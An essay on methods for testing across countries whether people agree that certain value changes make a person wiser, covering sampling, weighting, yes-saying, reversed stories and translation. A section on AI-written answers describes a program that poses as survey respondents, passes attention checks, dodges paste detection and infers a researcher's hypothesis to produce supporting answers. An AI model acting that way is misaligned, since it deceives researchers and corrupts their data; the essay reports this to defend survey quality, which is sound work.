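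Sampling and interviewing are less strict in practice than the rules suggest. The World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea* explains that the team left out Jeju Island because it had less than 1% of the population. The association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Serbia* reports that about two thirds of the interviewers were undergraduates. Their being students probably matters little for most questions, but a parent might hesitate to tell a student interviewer that discipline matters more than curiosity. The rules of an earlier wave, kept in the catalogue of IHSN, a network that archives household surveys, even allowed quotas inside small, randomly chosen areas because full probability samples could cost too much.

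Wave 8 began in January 2024 and should run until 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. The European Values Study, the survey's partner in Europe, began fieldwork in the first country of its *Survey 2026* in December 2025. In April 2026 the World Values Survey still listed data files only for Waves 1 to 7, so the figures in the table remain the latest that allow a broad comparison.

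Some national teams have published Wave 8 results, which suggest that the table is going out of date. In Greece, diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025) found that the share picking obedience had fallen from 26% in 2017 to 14%, while independence had risen from 42% to 55% and imagination from 17% to 22%. Hard work barely changed, from 74% to 72%. But the Greek team interviewed some of its 1,200 participants at home and others through the online panel company Cint. People who join panels may care less about obedience than other Greeks do, so it is hard to say how much Greece has changed.

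Household interviews can also produce a lopsided sample. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* lists 2,306 participants for Wave 8, of whom 1,370 were women and 928 were men. South Sulawesi supplied 215 participants and West Java 306, though West Java has about five times as many people. Statisticians can correct such imbalances by weighting, but only within limits, which a worked example below shows.

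### Household, telephone and online samples

Few teams could afford to copy the World Values Survey in every country. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the British part of Wave 8 has a £1 million grant. The previous British wave had 3,056 participants. If the new one is as large, the grant comes to about £330 per participant, although it pays for more than interviews. On an opt-in panel, paying people £9 an hour for a 15-minute survey would cost £2.25 each before fees.

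Two surveys from 2025 fall between these extremes. For *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries. It interviewed people by telephone in 13 mostly wealthy countries and in person in ten others, including India, Nigeria, Mexico and Indonesia. In Australia and the United States it used probability panels, which people can join only if they are randomly selected and invited. Outside the United States it surveyed 28,333 adults, an average of nearly 1,200 per country.

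UNDP relied much more on the telephone, using it in 19 of its 21 countries, including Nigeria and India. In the other two, Germany and the United States, people answered through probability web panels. Telephone interviewers dialled random numbers with quotas for age, gender and education "in some cases", but UNDP does not explain in its published method how they found people in the others. UNDP recommends telephone interviews especially for short surveys.

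| Method | Who is likely to be missing | What participants can do | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household interview | People in remote or unsafe areas | Look at cards, hear a story read aloud, answer many questions | Highest |
| Telephone | People without a phone or who ignore unknown callers | Answer short questions | Moderate |
| Probability web panel | People in the many countries that have no such panel | Read stories and type answers | Moderate once the panel exists |
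| Opt-in panel | People who are offline or never signed up | Read stories and type answers | Lowest |

Pew's division of labour suits a transition story better than UNDP's. Where many people are offline or read with difficulty, an interviewer can show the cards and read the story aloud, while people elsewhere can read it on a screen. But the method then differs between countries, and some people are more likely to say yes to an interviewer than on a screen. To measure this effect, the team could randomly assign participants in one country to either method and compare their answers.

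### Separating interviews from judgments

Participants in the American trial had to type answers to a chatbot before they judged any stories. This excludes people who cannot write comfortably or have no suitable device, and many others will find a chatbot unfamiliar. Poushter and colleagues asked people how much they had heard or read about AI. Only 12% of Kenyans, 14% of Indians and 17% of Nigerians answered "a lot", compared with 47% of Americans. In Greece, 68% of adults under 35 gave that answer, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and older. Having heard about AI doesn't mean being able to use it, but people at ease with a chatbot would clearly be an unusual sample in Kenya.

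The interviews and the judgments need different samples. The interviews should find the values that people in a country hold, including those no American put forward, and a small, varied group is enough for this. If a share $p$ of the population holds a value, the chance that none of $n$ randomly chosen people holds it is $(1-p)^n$. With 60 interviews, a team has about a 95% chance of meeting someone who holds a value shared by 5% of the population. For a value shared by 2%, it needs about 150 interviews for the same chance. Human interviewers could talk to participants in their own language and write the cards with them, so participants wouldn't have to type.

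The formula only works if the people who hold the value can end up in the sample. A sample of sixty graduates from the capital may include no one who holds a value that is common in villages. A team that can't choose interviewees at random should at least seek out people of different ages, religions, regions and levels of education.

The judgments need a large, separate sample. In each country, 1,000 or more people could each read a few stories from a fixed set and answer yes, no or not sure. This takes minutes and requires no typing. It also stops people from judging only the stories closest to their own concerns, as participants did in the American trial.

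Separating the story judgments from the interview removes any effect the interview has on them. In the original trial, Americans judged the stories after a conversation about what they really valued, which may have made them more thoughtful or readier to see growth in someone else's change of values. A team should therefore include an American sample that judges the same stories without the interview. If its answers differ from those of Americans who had the interview first, the missing interview, rather than the country, may explain a difference between the original trial's results and Nigeria's.

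### How a panel can hide a reversal

Online panels tend to attract people with more education, which can make two countries look alike when they are not. Suppose 70% of graduates endorse the upgrade in both country A and country B. Among people without a degree, 60% endorse it in A and 35% in B. Graduates make up 40% of A's population and 10% of B's, but 80% of the panel in both. Endorsement would then be 68% in A's panel and 63% in B's, but 64% in A's population and 38.5% in B's.

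| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68% | 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 35% = 63% |
| Population | 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 60% = 64% | 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 35% = 38.5% |

In the populations, the gap between the countries is 25.5 points, and most people in B do not endorse the upgrade. A team that looked only at the panels would find a gap of five points and a clear majority endorsing the upgrade in each country, so it would wrongly report that the upgrade replicates. A larger panel would make the team more confident without correcting the error.

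Weighting can repair this particular error. The team counts each graduate in B's panel as 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 of a person and everyone else as 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 people, which brings the estimate back to 38.5%. The price is precision, because the result now depends almost entirely on the few participants without a degree. The effective sample size under weights $w_i$ is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

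For a panel of 1,000, this gives about 500 in A but only about 246 in B. The margin of error in B grows from 3 to 6 points.

But weighting by education assumes that panel members without a degree answer like other people without a degree, and they may not. In B, the panel members without a degree could be mostly young people in cities who spend a lot of time online, while others without a degree are mostly older and live in villages. If 55% of the panel members without a degree endorse the upgrade, the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 55% = 56.5%. The team then reports a majority that does not exist, even though it weighted correctly by education. Adding age and region to the weights may help, but weights cannot account for people missing from the panel, such as those who cannot read.

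In the Greek sample, the share choosing imagination differed more by age than by education, so education may not be the right variable to weight by. Among the best educated, 24% chose it, compared with 18% of the least educated. Among those under 25, 40% chose it, compared with 16% of those aged 65 and over. Only about 100 people in the sample were under 25, so their figure could be off by about 10 points, but the age gap is too wide to be due to chance.

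A simple test is to ask the panel the child-qualities question too. If 25% of a weighted Nigerian panel pick obedience, compared with 58% in the World Values Survey, the panel's members probably differ from other Nigerians in the way that matters for this story. A smaller gap would be hard to interpret because opinion can shift in eight years, and a panel that passes could still give misleading answers about the upgrade. PRISM and Global Dialogues would need the same test. The better check is a probability sample in at least one country where the team expects the panel's answers to be misleading.

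### Differences inside a country

A national percentage can also hide disagreement between groups. If 60% of Brazilians endorse the upgrade, that could mean 60% of every group, or nearly all young Brazilians and few old ones. Researchers have long disputed whether differences are larger between nations or within them. The answer determines whether researchers should spend their money on more countries or on larger samples in each.

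Wightman, Bied and De Bie provide indirect evidence in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (August 2026). They put the European Social Survey's questions on values and opinions to ten language models and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of each of 50,116 people in 30 countries. They then tried to predict the scores from the person's country, from 15 social characteristics such as education, income, age and religion, or from both.

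Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 characteristics together. Country and the characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%. Wightman and colleagues also reweighted the countries so that each had about the same social make-up, and the gaps between them barely shrank. So correcting for education or religion is unlikely to remove the differences between countries, at least in Europe.

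However, the result depends on the questions. Twenty-one of them briefly describe a fictional person and ask how much the respondent is like that person. Country explained much less on these questions for most of the models, both in absolute terms and compared with the social characteristics. A transition story is also about a fictional person and what they care about, so judgments of it may well resemble answers to these questions more than opinions on politics, though this is a guess. Two people can also be equally far from a model's answers in opposite directions, and the scores would not show that they disagree.

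In the worked example, a degree raised support by 10 points in A and by 35 in B. Wightman and colleagues found that letting the effects of social characteristics differ by country improved the predictions only moderately, which suggests that education or religion has much the same effect across Europe. If that held everywhere, the reversal in B would be unusual. But they cite research that found the opposite for personal values, and nobody has checked whether the effects on support for value upgrades are similar in Nigeria or China.

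A study should plan to report results by age, education, religion and type of settlement, and recruit enough people in each group. A group of one hundred is too small to show much about a modest disagreement. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, the South African team for Wave 8 roughly tripled the usual sample because the population is so diverse. Tripling the sample would be a good choice for any country where the team suspects that regions or religious groups disagree.

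### Answers written by AI

Researchers who recruit online now have to ask whether people wrote the answers. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) describes a program that Sean Westwood, a political scientist, built to take surveys on its own. The program answers as a person of a given age, education and background, keeps track of its earlier answers, and adapts its writing to that person's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are meant to catch bots and careless participants. Language models have become much more capable since then.

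Some real participants also use AI to help write their answers. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero (2025) surveyed people on a popular recruitment platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. The researchers also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT's release. In a value-upgrade study, AI use would mostly damage the interviews, because each card is supposed to record what one person cares about.

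Answers generated by AI models could make the judgments appear to replicate when they don't. Suppose 40% of the real participants in a country endorse the upgrade, but one answer in five comes from a model that answers yes 95% of the time. Measured endorsement would then be 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, a majority. The same few models would be used in every country, so they would also make the countries look more alike. Westwood's program could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce answers that supported it. Asking about the same change in the opposite direction exposes a program that always answers yes, but not one that has inferred that the researcher expects participants to favor curiosity.

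AI-written answers are getting harder to detect, and trying to detect them can introduce bias. A survey page can record whether someone pasted an answer, but software can avoid this check by typing one letter at a time. Programs that claim to recognise AI-written text make more mistakes with some groups of writers than with others. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, found that such programs wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native writers. A team that used them on English answers from Nigeria and the United States might wrongly exclude more Nigerians than Americans.

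Controlling who can take part is safer. If a team draws addresses at random and sends each a single-use code, one person cannot use a program to fill hundreds of places, though a participant can still ask a chatbot for help. An interviewer who sits with the participant prevents both. The team could compare its panel with even 200 such interviews in a country, and a large difference would be a reason to distrust the panel, whatever the cause.

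### Where fieldwork is restricted

That comparison will not be possible everywhere. Pew's 25 countries do not include Egypt, Russia or China, which is among the most informative countries for the running example. UNDP reached people in all three by telephone. In China, foreign organisations have to work through licensed local firms and need official approval for social surveys. OpenAI does not offer its models there, so the interviews would need a Chinese model or human interviewers.

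Permission may also depend on the topic. A story about a boy's homework should cause little trouble in most places, but if the story is about a protest or leaving a religion, the authorities could refuse permission or participants could give the answer they think is safe. If a story is too sensitive for one country, the team should leave that country out of the comparison for that story and report the omission, because softening the text only there would make the results impossible to compare.

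Even where a survey goes ahead, it may not reach some regions. The World Values Survey's standards for Wave 8 require a sample that covers at least 95% of the population. If 52% of the people covered endorse an upgrade but everyone in the missing 5% would reject it, support in the whole population is only 49.4%. So a team that has left out a region with a distinct religion or language should not report a narrow majority in its sample as a national majority.

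## Choosing the value changes and writing the stories

The cheapest study would translate the American stories and ask people elsewhere to judge them. If most Nigerians said that moving from discipline to curiosity makes a person wiser, the team would know that they agree with Americans about that change. It wouldn't know whether they think another change, such as moving from curiosity to a child's duty to the family, adds more wisdom, because no American story describes it.

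### Imported and local upgrades

Cross-cultural psychologists call a concept "emic" if people inside a culture use it themselves, and "etic" if researchers apply it to several cultures to compare them. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined both words in the 1950s, from "phonemic" and "phonetic". The psychologist John Berry later used "imposed etic" for a concept that researchers take from one culture and assume will fit the others. An American upgrade in a Nigerian questionnaire is an imposed etic, or more simply an imported upgrade.

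The alternative is a crossed design. The team interviews people in every country, writes values cards with them and looks for possible upgrades among those cards. People in every country then judge the upgrades from all the countries, so Americans also judge changes that no American proposed. Berry called a concept that holds up after this kind of work a "derived etic".

Even local interviews bring in outside assumptions, because the card and the story both come from an American project. A card lists what one person attends to when choosing, and a story describes a private realisation that changes how the narrator chooses from then on. Smith, Vignoles and colleagues point out in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles* that people in more collectivist cultures more often see actions as responses to what a situation requires, and are less likely to describe themselves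 as the same in every setting. An interviewer in such a culture should be ready to hear about a change of role, such as becoming an eldest son's guardian, and to write a story in which the narrator learns from that change.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) used a crossed design to study how people interpret fiction. Wu and Piper took the plot summary of one novel from each of 14 pairs of language and country, such as Portuguese and Brazil, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three readers per language then wrote the moral of each story, which gave 588 morals. For the same story, morals written in different languages averaged 0.42 on a software measure of similarity in meaning. Morals written in the same language averaged only 0.011 higher, a difference that could be due to chance. So readers in different countries may draw much the same lesson from a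 story, but they could still disagree about whether it is wise.

### What the crossed design costs

Wu and Piper used one story per country to save money, and three readers are far too few to show what most people in a country think. A value-upgrade study needs more stories and more readers. For example, each country could contribute two upgrades, each of which would need two stories (one for each direction, as explained below). Each participant could read five stories, and the team could aim for 250 readings of every story in every country.

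| Countries | Upgrades | Texts, with one language per country | Readers per country | Readers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 36 | 600 | 1,800 |
| 6 | 12 | 144 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 12 | 24 | 576 | 2,400 | 28,800 |

Doubling the number of countries quadruples the number of texts and readers. But for a given number of upgrades, the crossed design needs no more readers than the simple one. Testing 12 American upgrades in six countries would also take 7,200 people. The crossed design costs more because the team has to interview people in every country and translate from six languages instead of one. It also tests only two upgrades from each country, a tiny part of a graph with 100 edges, like the American one. A team could test more upgrades by having each country judge all its own and a random selection of the others.

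With so few places, the team should choose upgrades that people in at least one other country have a reason to reject, rather than those with the highest share of yes answers in a pilot. Some of those shares will be high by luck and will fall when the team asks again, even in the same country. The team should also include a pair where it expects no upgrade, such as curiosity and a healthy family environment. Participants in the American trial saw neither as better. If participants in every country in the new study strongly favor one of the two, something is probably wrong with the stories.

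### Why readers say yes

GPT-4 wrote the original stories to be convincing, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they crafted the stories to imply a gain in wisdom. The narrator of the curiosity story was exhausted, is now happy, and explains what they have learned, so a reader who answers "no" has to contradict the only account of what happened. Wu and Piper cite psychological research suggesting that values implied by a story can persuade people more than explicit moral instruction.

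Klingefjord and colleagues see an advantage in this and compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote and often learn from each other. However, a transition story gives reasons for only one side, while people in a deliberative assembly hear reasons from several.

Some people also tend to say yes whatever the question, a habit called acquiescence. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick put the effect at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Acquiescence varies between countries, so it can distort some countries' results more than others. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of seven surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. The surveys had asked different questions of different samples, but their estimates of a nation's acquiescence mostly correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7. *Clusters of cultures*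 cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. Acquiescence can also vary within a country. Javeline (1999), in *Response Effects in Polite Cultures*, ran six experiments with question wording in a survey of 1,986 adults in Kazakhstan and found more acquiescence among ethnic Kazakhs than among ethnic Russians.

A country's level of acquiescence, or yes-saying, depends on the type of question, so a team can't look up one figure per country and subtract it. Smith and colleagues compared two types of question in 55 cultural groups from 33 nations. When people rated how far they agreed with statements, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favour harmony and openness to influence. But when people rated how similar they were to a person described to them, it was strongest in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency.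 A transition story is neither type, so the team has to measure acquiescence on the stories themselves.

The "not sure" answer may have a similar problem. *The way we remember and report*, an experiment on eyewitness memory, found that Western Europeans admitted to guessing or being unsure more often than participants from sub-Saharan Africa did. If Nigerians avoid "not sure" in the same way, they may give more yes answers than Americans who are equally undecided.

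### Reversed stories and the directional score

The remedy is to write a second story in which the narrator moves from curiosity to discipline. The narrator used to follow whatever seemed interesting and had a drawer full of abandoned projects. Then a friend who practised the piano every morning persuaded them to spend half an hour on astronomy each evening, whether they felt like it or not. A year later they could find their way around the night sky, and they concluded that they could not have learned this through curiosity alone, without discipline.

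A computer randomly assigns each participant to the forward or the reversed story. The directional score is the share who say "wiser" to the forward story minus the share who say it to the reversed story. Take three imaginary countries:

| Country | Forward story: "wiser" | Reversed story: "wiser" | Directional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| Y | 75% | 70% | +5 points |
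| Z | 80% | 85% | −5 points |

The original trial used only forward stories and a majority rule. Under that rule, the upgrade would pass in all three countries, and support would look strongest in Z. The reversed stories show that only people in X clearly think curiosity is the wiser value. With 500 readers for each story, the margin of error is about 6 points in Y and 5 in Z, so people in Y may have no preference, and people in Z may lean slightly towards discipline.

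Acquiescence may not be the only reason for the high shares in Y. A rigid person can learn from curiosity and a scattered person from discipline, so someone could sincerely say yes to both stories. But that person doesn't think curiosity replaces discipline, which an edge in the moral graph would require. A score near zero is therefore the right result whether people say yes to both stories sincerely or out of acquiescence.

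Locke and Baik (2009), in *Does an Acquiescent Response Style Explain Why Koreans are Less Consistent*, provide the closest precedent. They asked 60 American and 52 Korean students how far they agreed with statements such as "Wisdom is more important to me than pleasure", and later showed them the same statements with the values swapped. The Koreans contradicted themselves more. Some contradictions are what yes-saying would produce by chance. If someone gives yes-or-no answers at random and says yes with probability $p$, the chance of giving the same answer to both statements, and so contradicting themselves, is

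$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 50% for someone who says yes half the time and about 63% for someone who says yes three quarters of the time. Once Locke and Baik allowed for how each student used the answer scale, country explained 3% of the variation in consistency instead of 6%. They warn that the differences are small and may depend on the sample and the scale. Koreans and Americans might therefore differ little in yes-saying on the transition stories, but reversed stories are needed to check this.

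Locke and Baik showed both versions to the same people. With transition stories, it is better to show each version to a separate group, because a reader who recognises the first story in the second may work out what the researchers are testing or answer only to seem consistent.

### Separating direction from yes-saying

Yes-saying can make the directional score smaller. Suppose a fifth of the people in X start saying yes to every story. The shares rise from 70% to 76% and from 30% to 44%, so the score falls from 40 to 32 points, although nobody has changed their mind about curiosity. The score is still positive, but people in X now seem less convinced than before.

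Scores also shrink when most people say yes to both stories, because neither share can exceed 100%. A common way to deal with this is to imagine that each reader has an inner impression of how much the narrator gained and says yes if it passes a certain point. Let $a$ stand for how readily people in a country say yes to any such story, and $d$ for how much more they favour the forward direction. If impressions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the shares saying yes to the forward and reversed stories are

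$$F = \Phi(a + d), \qquad R = \Phi(a - d)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. Its inverse, the probit, turns a share back into a position on the scale, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(F) - \Phi^{-1}(R)}{2}, \qquad a = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(F) + \Phi^{-1}(R)}{2}$$

So direction is half the difference between the transformed shares, and yes-saying is half their sum. X has a direction of 0.52 and no yes-saying. Y has a direction of 0.07 and yes-saying of 0.60, and Z has −0.10 and 0.94. Direction always has the same sign as the directional score, so choosing between the two measures only affects comparisons of strength.

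Those comparisons can change a lot. If 97% of people in one country say yes to the forward story and 90% to the reversed one, the score is +7. In another country, with shares of 62% and 38%, it is +24. The probit version gives a direction of about 0.3 for both, but it is unreliable when nearly everyone says yes. If 500 people in the first country read the forward story, five more yes answers would raise the share to 98% and the direction from 0.30 to 0.39. If a pilot gives shares this high, the team should make the stories less glowing or offer more answers, such as "much wiser", "a little wiser", "no wiser" and "less wise".

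The probit version also assumes that yes-saying makes everyone in a country somewhat more willing to agree. If instead a fifth of readers agree with everything, as in the example above, the direction in X comes out at 0.43 rather than 0.52. The team could identify these readers by giving every participant one story that hardly anyone should endorse.

### Stories of unequal quality

A reversed story only works as a control if it is as good as the forward one. Suppose people in every country are equally open to both values, but the forward story is more moving. If yes-saying is 0.5 on the probit scale, and the difference in writing adds 0.25 for the forward story and subtracts 0.25 for the reversed one, then 77% say yes to the forward story and 60% to the reversed one. The score is about +17 in every country. The team would conclude that the upgrade is universal, when it has only shown that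 one story is better written. Differences between countries would still be informative, as long as readers everywhere noticed the better writing to the same extent.

The stories for the two directions of a value change should have the same length and structure, with one problem, one event, one realisation and an equally happy ending. The same author should write both, so that skill affects them equally. The team should use several authors across the pairs, because an author who believes in curiosity may write a half-hearted story about discipline. With four pairs of stories for each upgrade, the team can check whether the score depends on one unusually good story.

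The team could also have separate readers rate how vivid and believable each story is. But someone who thinks discipline is wiser will probably find the discipline story more believable, so these ratings partly measure the judgment the study is about. Asking about clarity and style separately reduces this problem, and the raters should come from several countries.

Some participants should see no story. They would read the two cards and one sentence saying that a person used to choose by the first value and now chooses by the second. Suppose 55% of them say "wiser" to the move towards curiosity and 45% to the move towards discipline. If the full stories raise these shares to 80% and 70%, they have made people readier to say yes without favouring either direction. If the shares become 85% and 50%, the story about moving towards curiosity has persuaded more people than the reversed one. Klingefjord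 and colleagues left open how far a convincing story can sway people, and this comparison would measure it in each country.

The story that hardly anyone should endorse could describe an arbitrary change, such as a narrator who used to plan the week on Sunday evening and now does it on Monday morning. It would have the same exhaustion, helpful friend and grateful conclusion as the other stories. If 60% of respondents in one country and 25% in another say that this narrator became wiser, the form of the story is producing many yes answers in the first country, regardless of the values it describes.

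### Who writes the stories

In the American trial, GPT-4 proposed the pairs and wrote the stories. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, December 2025) gives a reason to doubt that using a Chinese model instead would help in China. The researchers gave ten Chinese and ten American models a 36-item moral questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, then compared the answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. Models from both countries answered more like Americans on both surveys. On the World Values Survey questions, the lean toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made only a slight difference.

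On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, so the measure itself somewhat favours Americans. But each of the 20 models leaned towards the Americans much more than the Chinese average did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering a survey is different from writing a story, so a team should test the model it plans to use. Until then, it should not treat agreement between an American and a Chinese model about what counts as wiser as agreement between two cultures.

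Wu and Piper found a similar problem in a task closer to story writing. Morals written by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini varied much less between languages than those written by people, and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. Human evaluators still preferred the models' morals. A team that let readers pick the best stories could therefore end up with the model-written ones and lose the local values it had found in its interviews.

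People in each country should write some of the stories, and the team should compare the scores for stories by people and by models. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real transition stories from participants' chats might one day replace generated ones. Their appendix includes a full interview that could supply one. In it, a Christian participant recalls a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was mostly concerned about herself. She says that she has since matured in her faith and no longer considers herself pro-choice. She thinks she became wiser by moving towards scripture, but the winning card in the religious part of the American graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", stresses personal conscience and an individual's own relationship with faith. A story based on her life would be a fair test of whether the edge leading to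 that card depends on how GPT-4 wrote the story.

A real person's story can't be reversed, so the team needs real stories from people whose values changed in each direction. It should match the stories for length and detail. It should not simply count how many people report each direction, since most people probably describe their own changes as progress. Interviewers should record the stories in person where possible, because people may use AI to write them. Wu and Piper asked their writers not to use AI but still replaced about 12% of the morals because they looked too much like a model's.

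### Asking the same people again

A single answer may not show what a person thinks. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people on Prolific which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices appeared in every session. People almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed about a case, but in controversial cases they departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time.

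The analysis covers just 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, because many participants didn't complete enough sessions. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six repeated choices. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since people took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones. Their answers were least stable when, judging by their other choices, they saw the two patients as about equally deserving.

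If people give the opposite of their usual answer with probability $e$, the directional score is multiplied by $1 - 2e$. A score of 40 points becomes 29 when $e$ is 14%, and 36 when $e$ is 5%. Two countries could therefore have different scores only because people in one of them find the story harder to judge or are less used to surveys. To check this, the team should invite a few hundred participants in each country back after about two weeks.

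A transition story is much easier to remember than a pair of patients, so people may repeat their first answer from memory, which would make their judgments look more stable than they are. Half of those who return should therefore read a different story about the same change. If they change their answers more often than those who reread the first story, the wording of the stories or memory of the earlier answer probably explains part of the difference.

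### What a comparison of two values leaves out

Some people waver because they hold both values. Flanigan and Si (2026) study this case mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They consider someone who has several priorities for how an automated system should decide and has to choose between two options at a time. The person is in conflict if strong priorities favour opposite options, and indifferent if no priority favours either one. A forced choice hides both states and may produce an arbitrary answer. In simulations, letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

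Transition stories already allow "not sure", but that answer could come from a mother who cares deeply about both discipline and curiosity, from someone who cares about neither, or from someone who didn't follow the story. If 30% of people in both Mexico and Japan say "not sure", the two groups may mean different things. The team should let people choose among "both values matter and I can't rank them", "this change has nothing to do with wisdom" and "I don't understand the story".

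Flanigan and Si also show that comparisons of single cases can't capture some priorities, because those priorities concern how a system behaves across many cases. For example, no single choice can reveal that someone wants a system to treat different groups equally. The proofs are about choices between a system's decisions, but the same difficulty arises with values. A father in Lagos may agree that the narrator who discovered curiosity became wiser and still object to a model that gives every parent in the world the same advice. No set of transition stories would reveal his objection. After the stories, the team should ask directly whether an AI system should give advice based on the new value to every parent with this problem, to some of them, or to none.

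## Translating the stories, the values and the word "wiser"

After each transition story, participants say whether the narrator became wiser, but many languages have no exact match for that word. Spanish *sabio* can mean learned as well as wise. In the American story, the narrator discovers astronomy and reads about it for hours, so a Mexican participant could truthfully call the narrator *más sabio* without thinking that curiosity is a better guide than discipline. A good translation is only possible if people in different countries share an idea of wisdom that the translated word can express.

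### Who counts as wise

Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, looked for a shared idea of wisdom among about 2,700 people in 16 samples, from countries including Morocco, Slovakia, India, South Africa and Peru. The title refers to twelve countries, but the paper's description of the data refers to eleven.

Participants compared ten people, each facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. The ten included a scientist, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a 12-year-old, a 75-year-old and the participant. Each participant compared one of the ten, chosen at random, with the others on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically and caring for others' feelings. Participants then rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each person was.

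The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for answers that tend to go together, and found two dimensions. Reflective orientation covers thinking before acting, thinking logically and in many ways, controlling emotions and drawing on experience. Socio-emotional awareness covers care for people's feelings, attention to their perspectives and the humility to admit one might be wrong. In every region, people who seemed more reflective got higher ratings for wisdom. Socio-emotional awareness raised the ratings only of people who seemed highly reflective. When people seemed less reflective, participants on average rated the more caring ones as less wise.

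To check whether the dimensions meant the same everywhere, Rudnev and colleagues merged the samples into eight cultural regions and tested whether each characteristic was linked to each dimension equally strongly in every region. Most of these links, called loadings, were similar across regions, but they varied for considering someone else's perspective, noticing bodily expressions, and listening to nature or divinity. In China, considering someone else's perspective belonged firmly to socio-emotional awareness, while in India it counted towards reflection. Because participants compared people instead of rating them one at a time, the study could not test whether the regions also had the same baseline.

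People in different regions agreed almost perfectly about who was reflective (an average correlation of 0.97) and somewhat less about who was socially and emotionally aware (0.81). They also differed in how closely they linked the two qualities. The correlation between them was 0.88 in India, where a person who seemed high on one usually seemed high on the other, but only 0.33 in Morocco.

The people surveyed had a broadly similar picture of a wise person. They were students and other volunteers who were easy to reach, and merging samples, such as those from Japan and South Korea, may have hidden differences. Even a universal picture would not show that people agree on which value is wiser, because participants rated people rather than changes of value. Reflective orientation includes both controlling one's emotions, which resembles discipline, and thinking about an issue in many ways, which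 resembles curiosity. Two countries could therefore share the whole picture and still disagree about the narrator who gave up discipline for curiosity.

The results also don't show that the translated words for "wise" match. Reflective orientation correlated at 0.47 with ratings of wisdom and 0.50 with ratings of knowledge, and socio-emotional awareness at 0.23 and 0.21. If a translator had picked a word closer to "knowledgeable", the pattern would have looked much the same. Rudnev and colleagues worried more about "understanding", which can mean either comprehension or sympathy in English. Its Chinese counterpart, *lijie*, works differently. Reflective people got higher ratings for wisdom, knowledge and understanding in all eight regions, except for understanding in China, which may well be because of the word *lijie*.

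A team can test its word for "wiser" by comparing it with a paraphrase. In Mexico, it could ask half the participants whether the narrator became *más sabio* and the other half whether the narrator now understands better what really matters. If the directional score is about the same for both questions, the choice of wording doesn't affect the comparison. If *sabio* increases yes answers by a similar amount for the forward and reversed stories, it makes participants more likely to say yes without favouring either value.

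### Back-translation and team translation

The traditional check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. One translator translates the text into the new language, a second who hasn't seen the original translates it back, and the team compares the result with the original. Researchers can do this without being able to read the translation, which helps explain why the method is still common. In September 2026, a museum study called *When cultural meanings defy expectations* used it for Chinese-language questions about curiosity, "to ensure semantic equivalence". Back-translation catches omissions and plain mistakes, but a word-for-word translation can mislead readers even when its back-translation matches the original.

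The European Social Survey uses team translation instead. Survey researchers call it TRAPD, after its five steps: translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Under the *ESS Round 11 Translation Guidelines* (Dorer, 2022), at least two translators, who should live in the country being surveyed, translate into their mother tongue. Normally each translates the whole text independently. They then go through the drafts question by question with a reviewer who knows both translation and questionnaire design, and agree on a version. An adjudicator who understands the research settles any questions they cannot resolve. The team then tests the questions on people and records the reasons for its choices. The European Values Study reports in *The TRAPD method for survey translation* that it used the same approach in 2017.

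Countries that share a language may save time by giving each translator alternate groups of questions. A value-upgrade study should still give both stories about a pair of values to the same translator, just as one author should write both.

Dorer states that team translation is better than back-translation and no more expensive. The research she cites found that teams come up with more alternative translations and criticise them in a more balanced way, but it doesn't show whether respondents understand the final questions better. A value-upgrade study could test this by translating a few stories with both methods and randomly assigning each participant one version.

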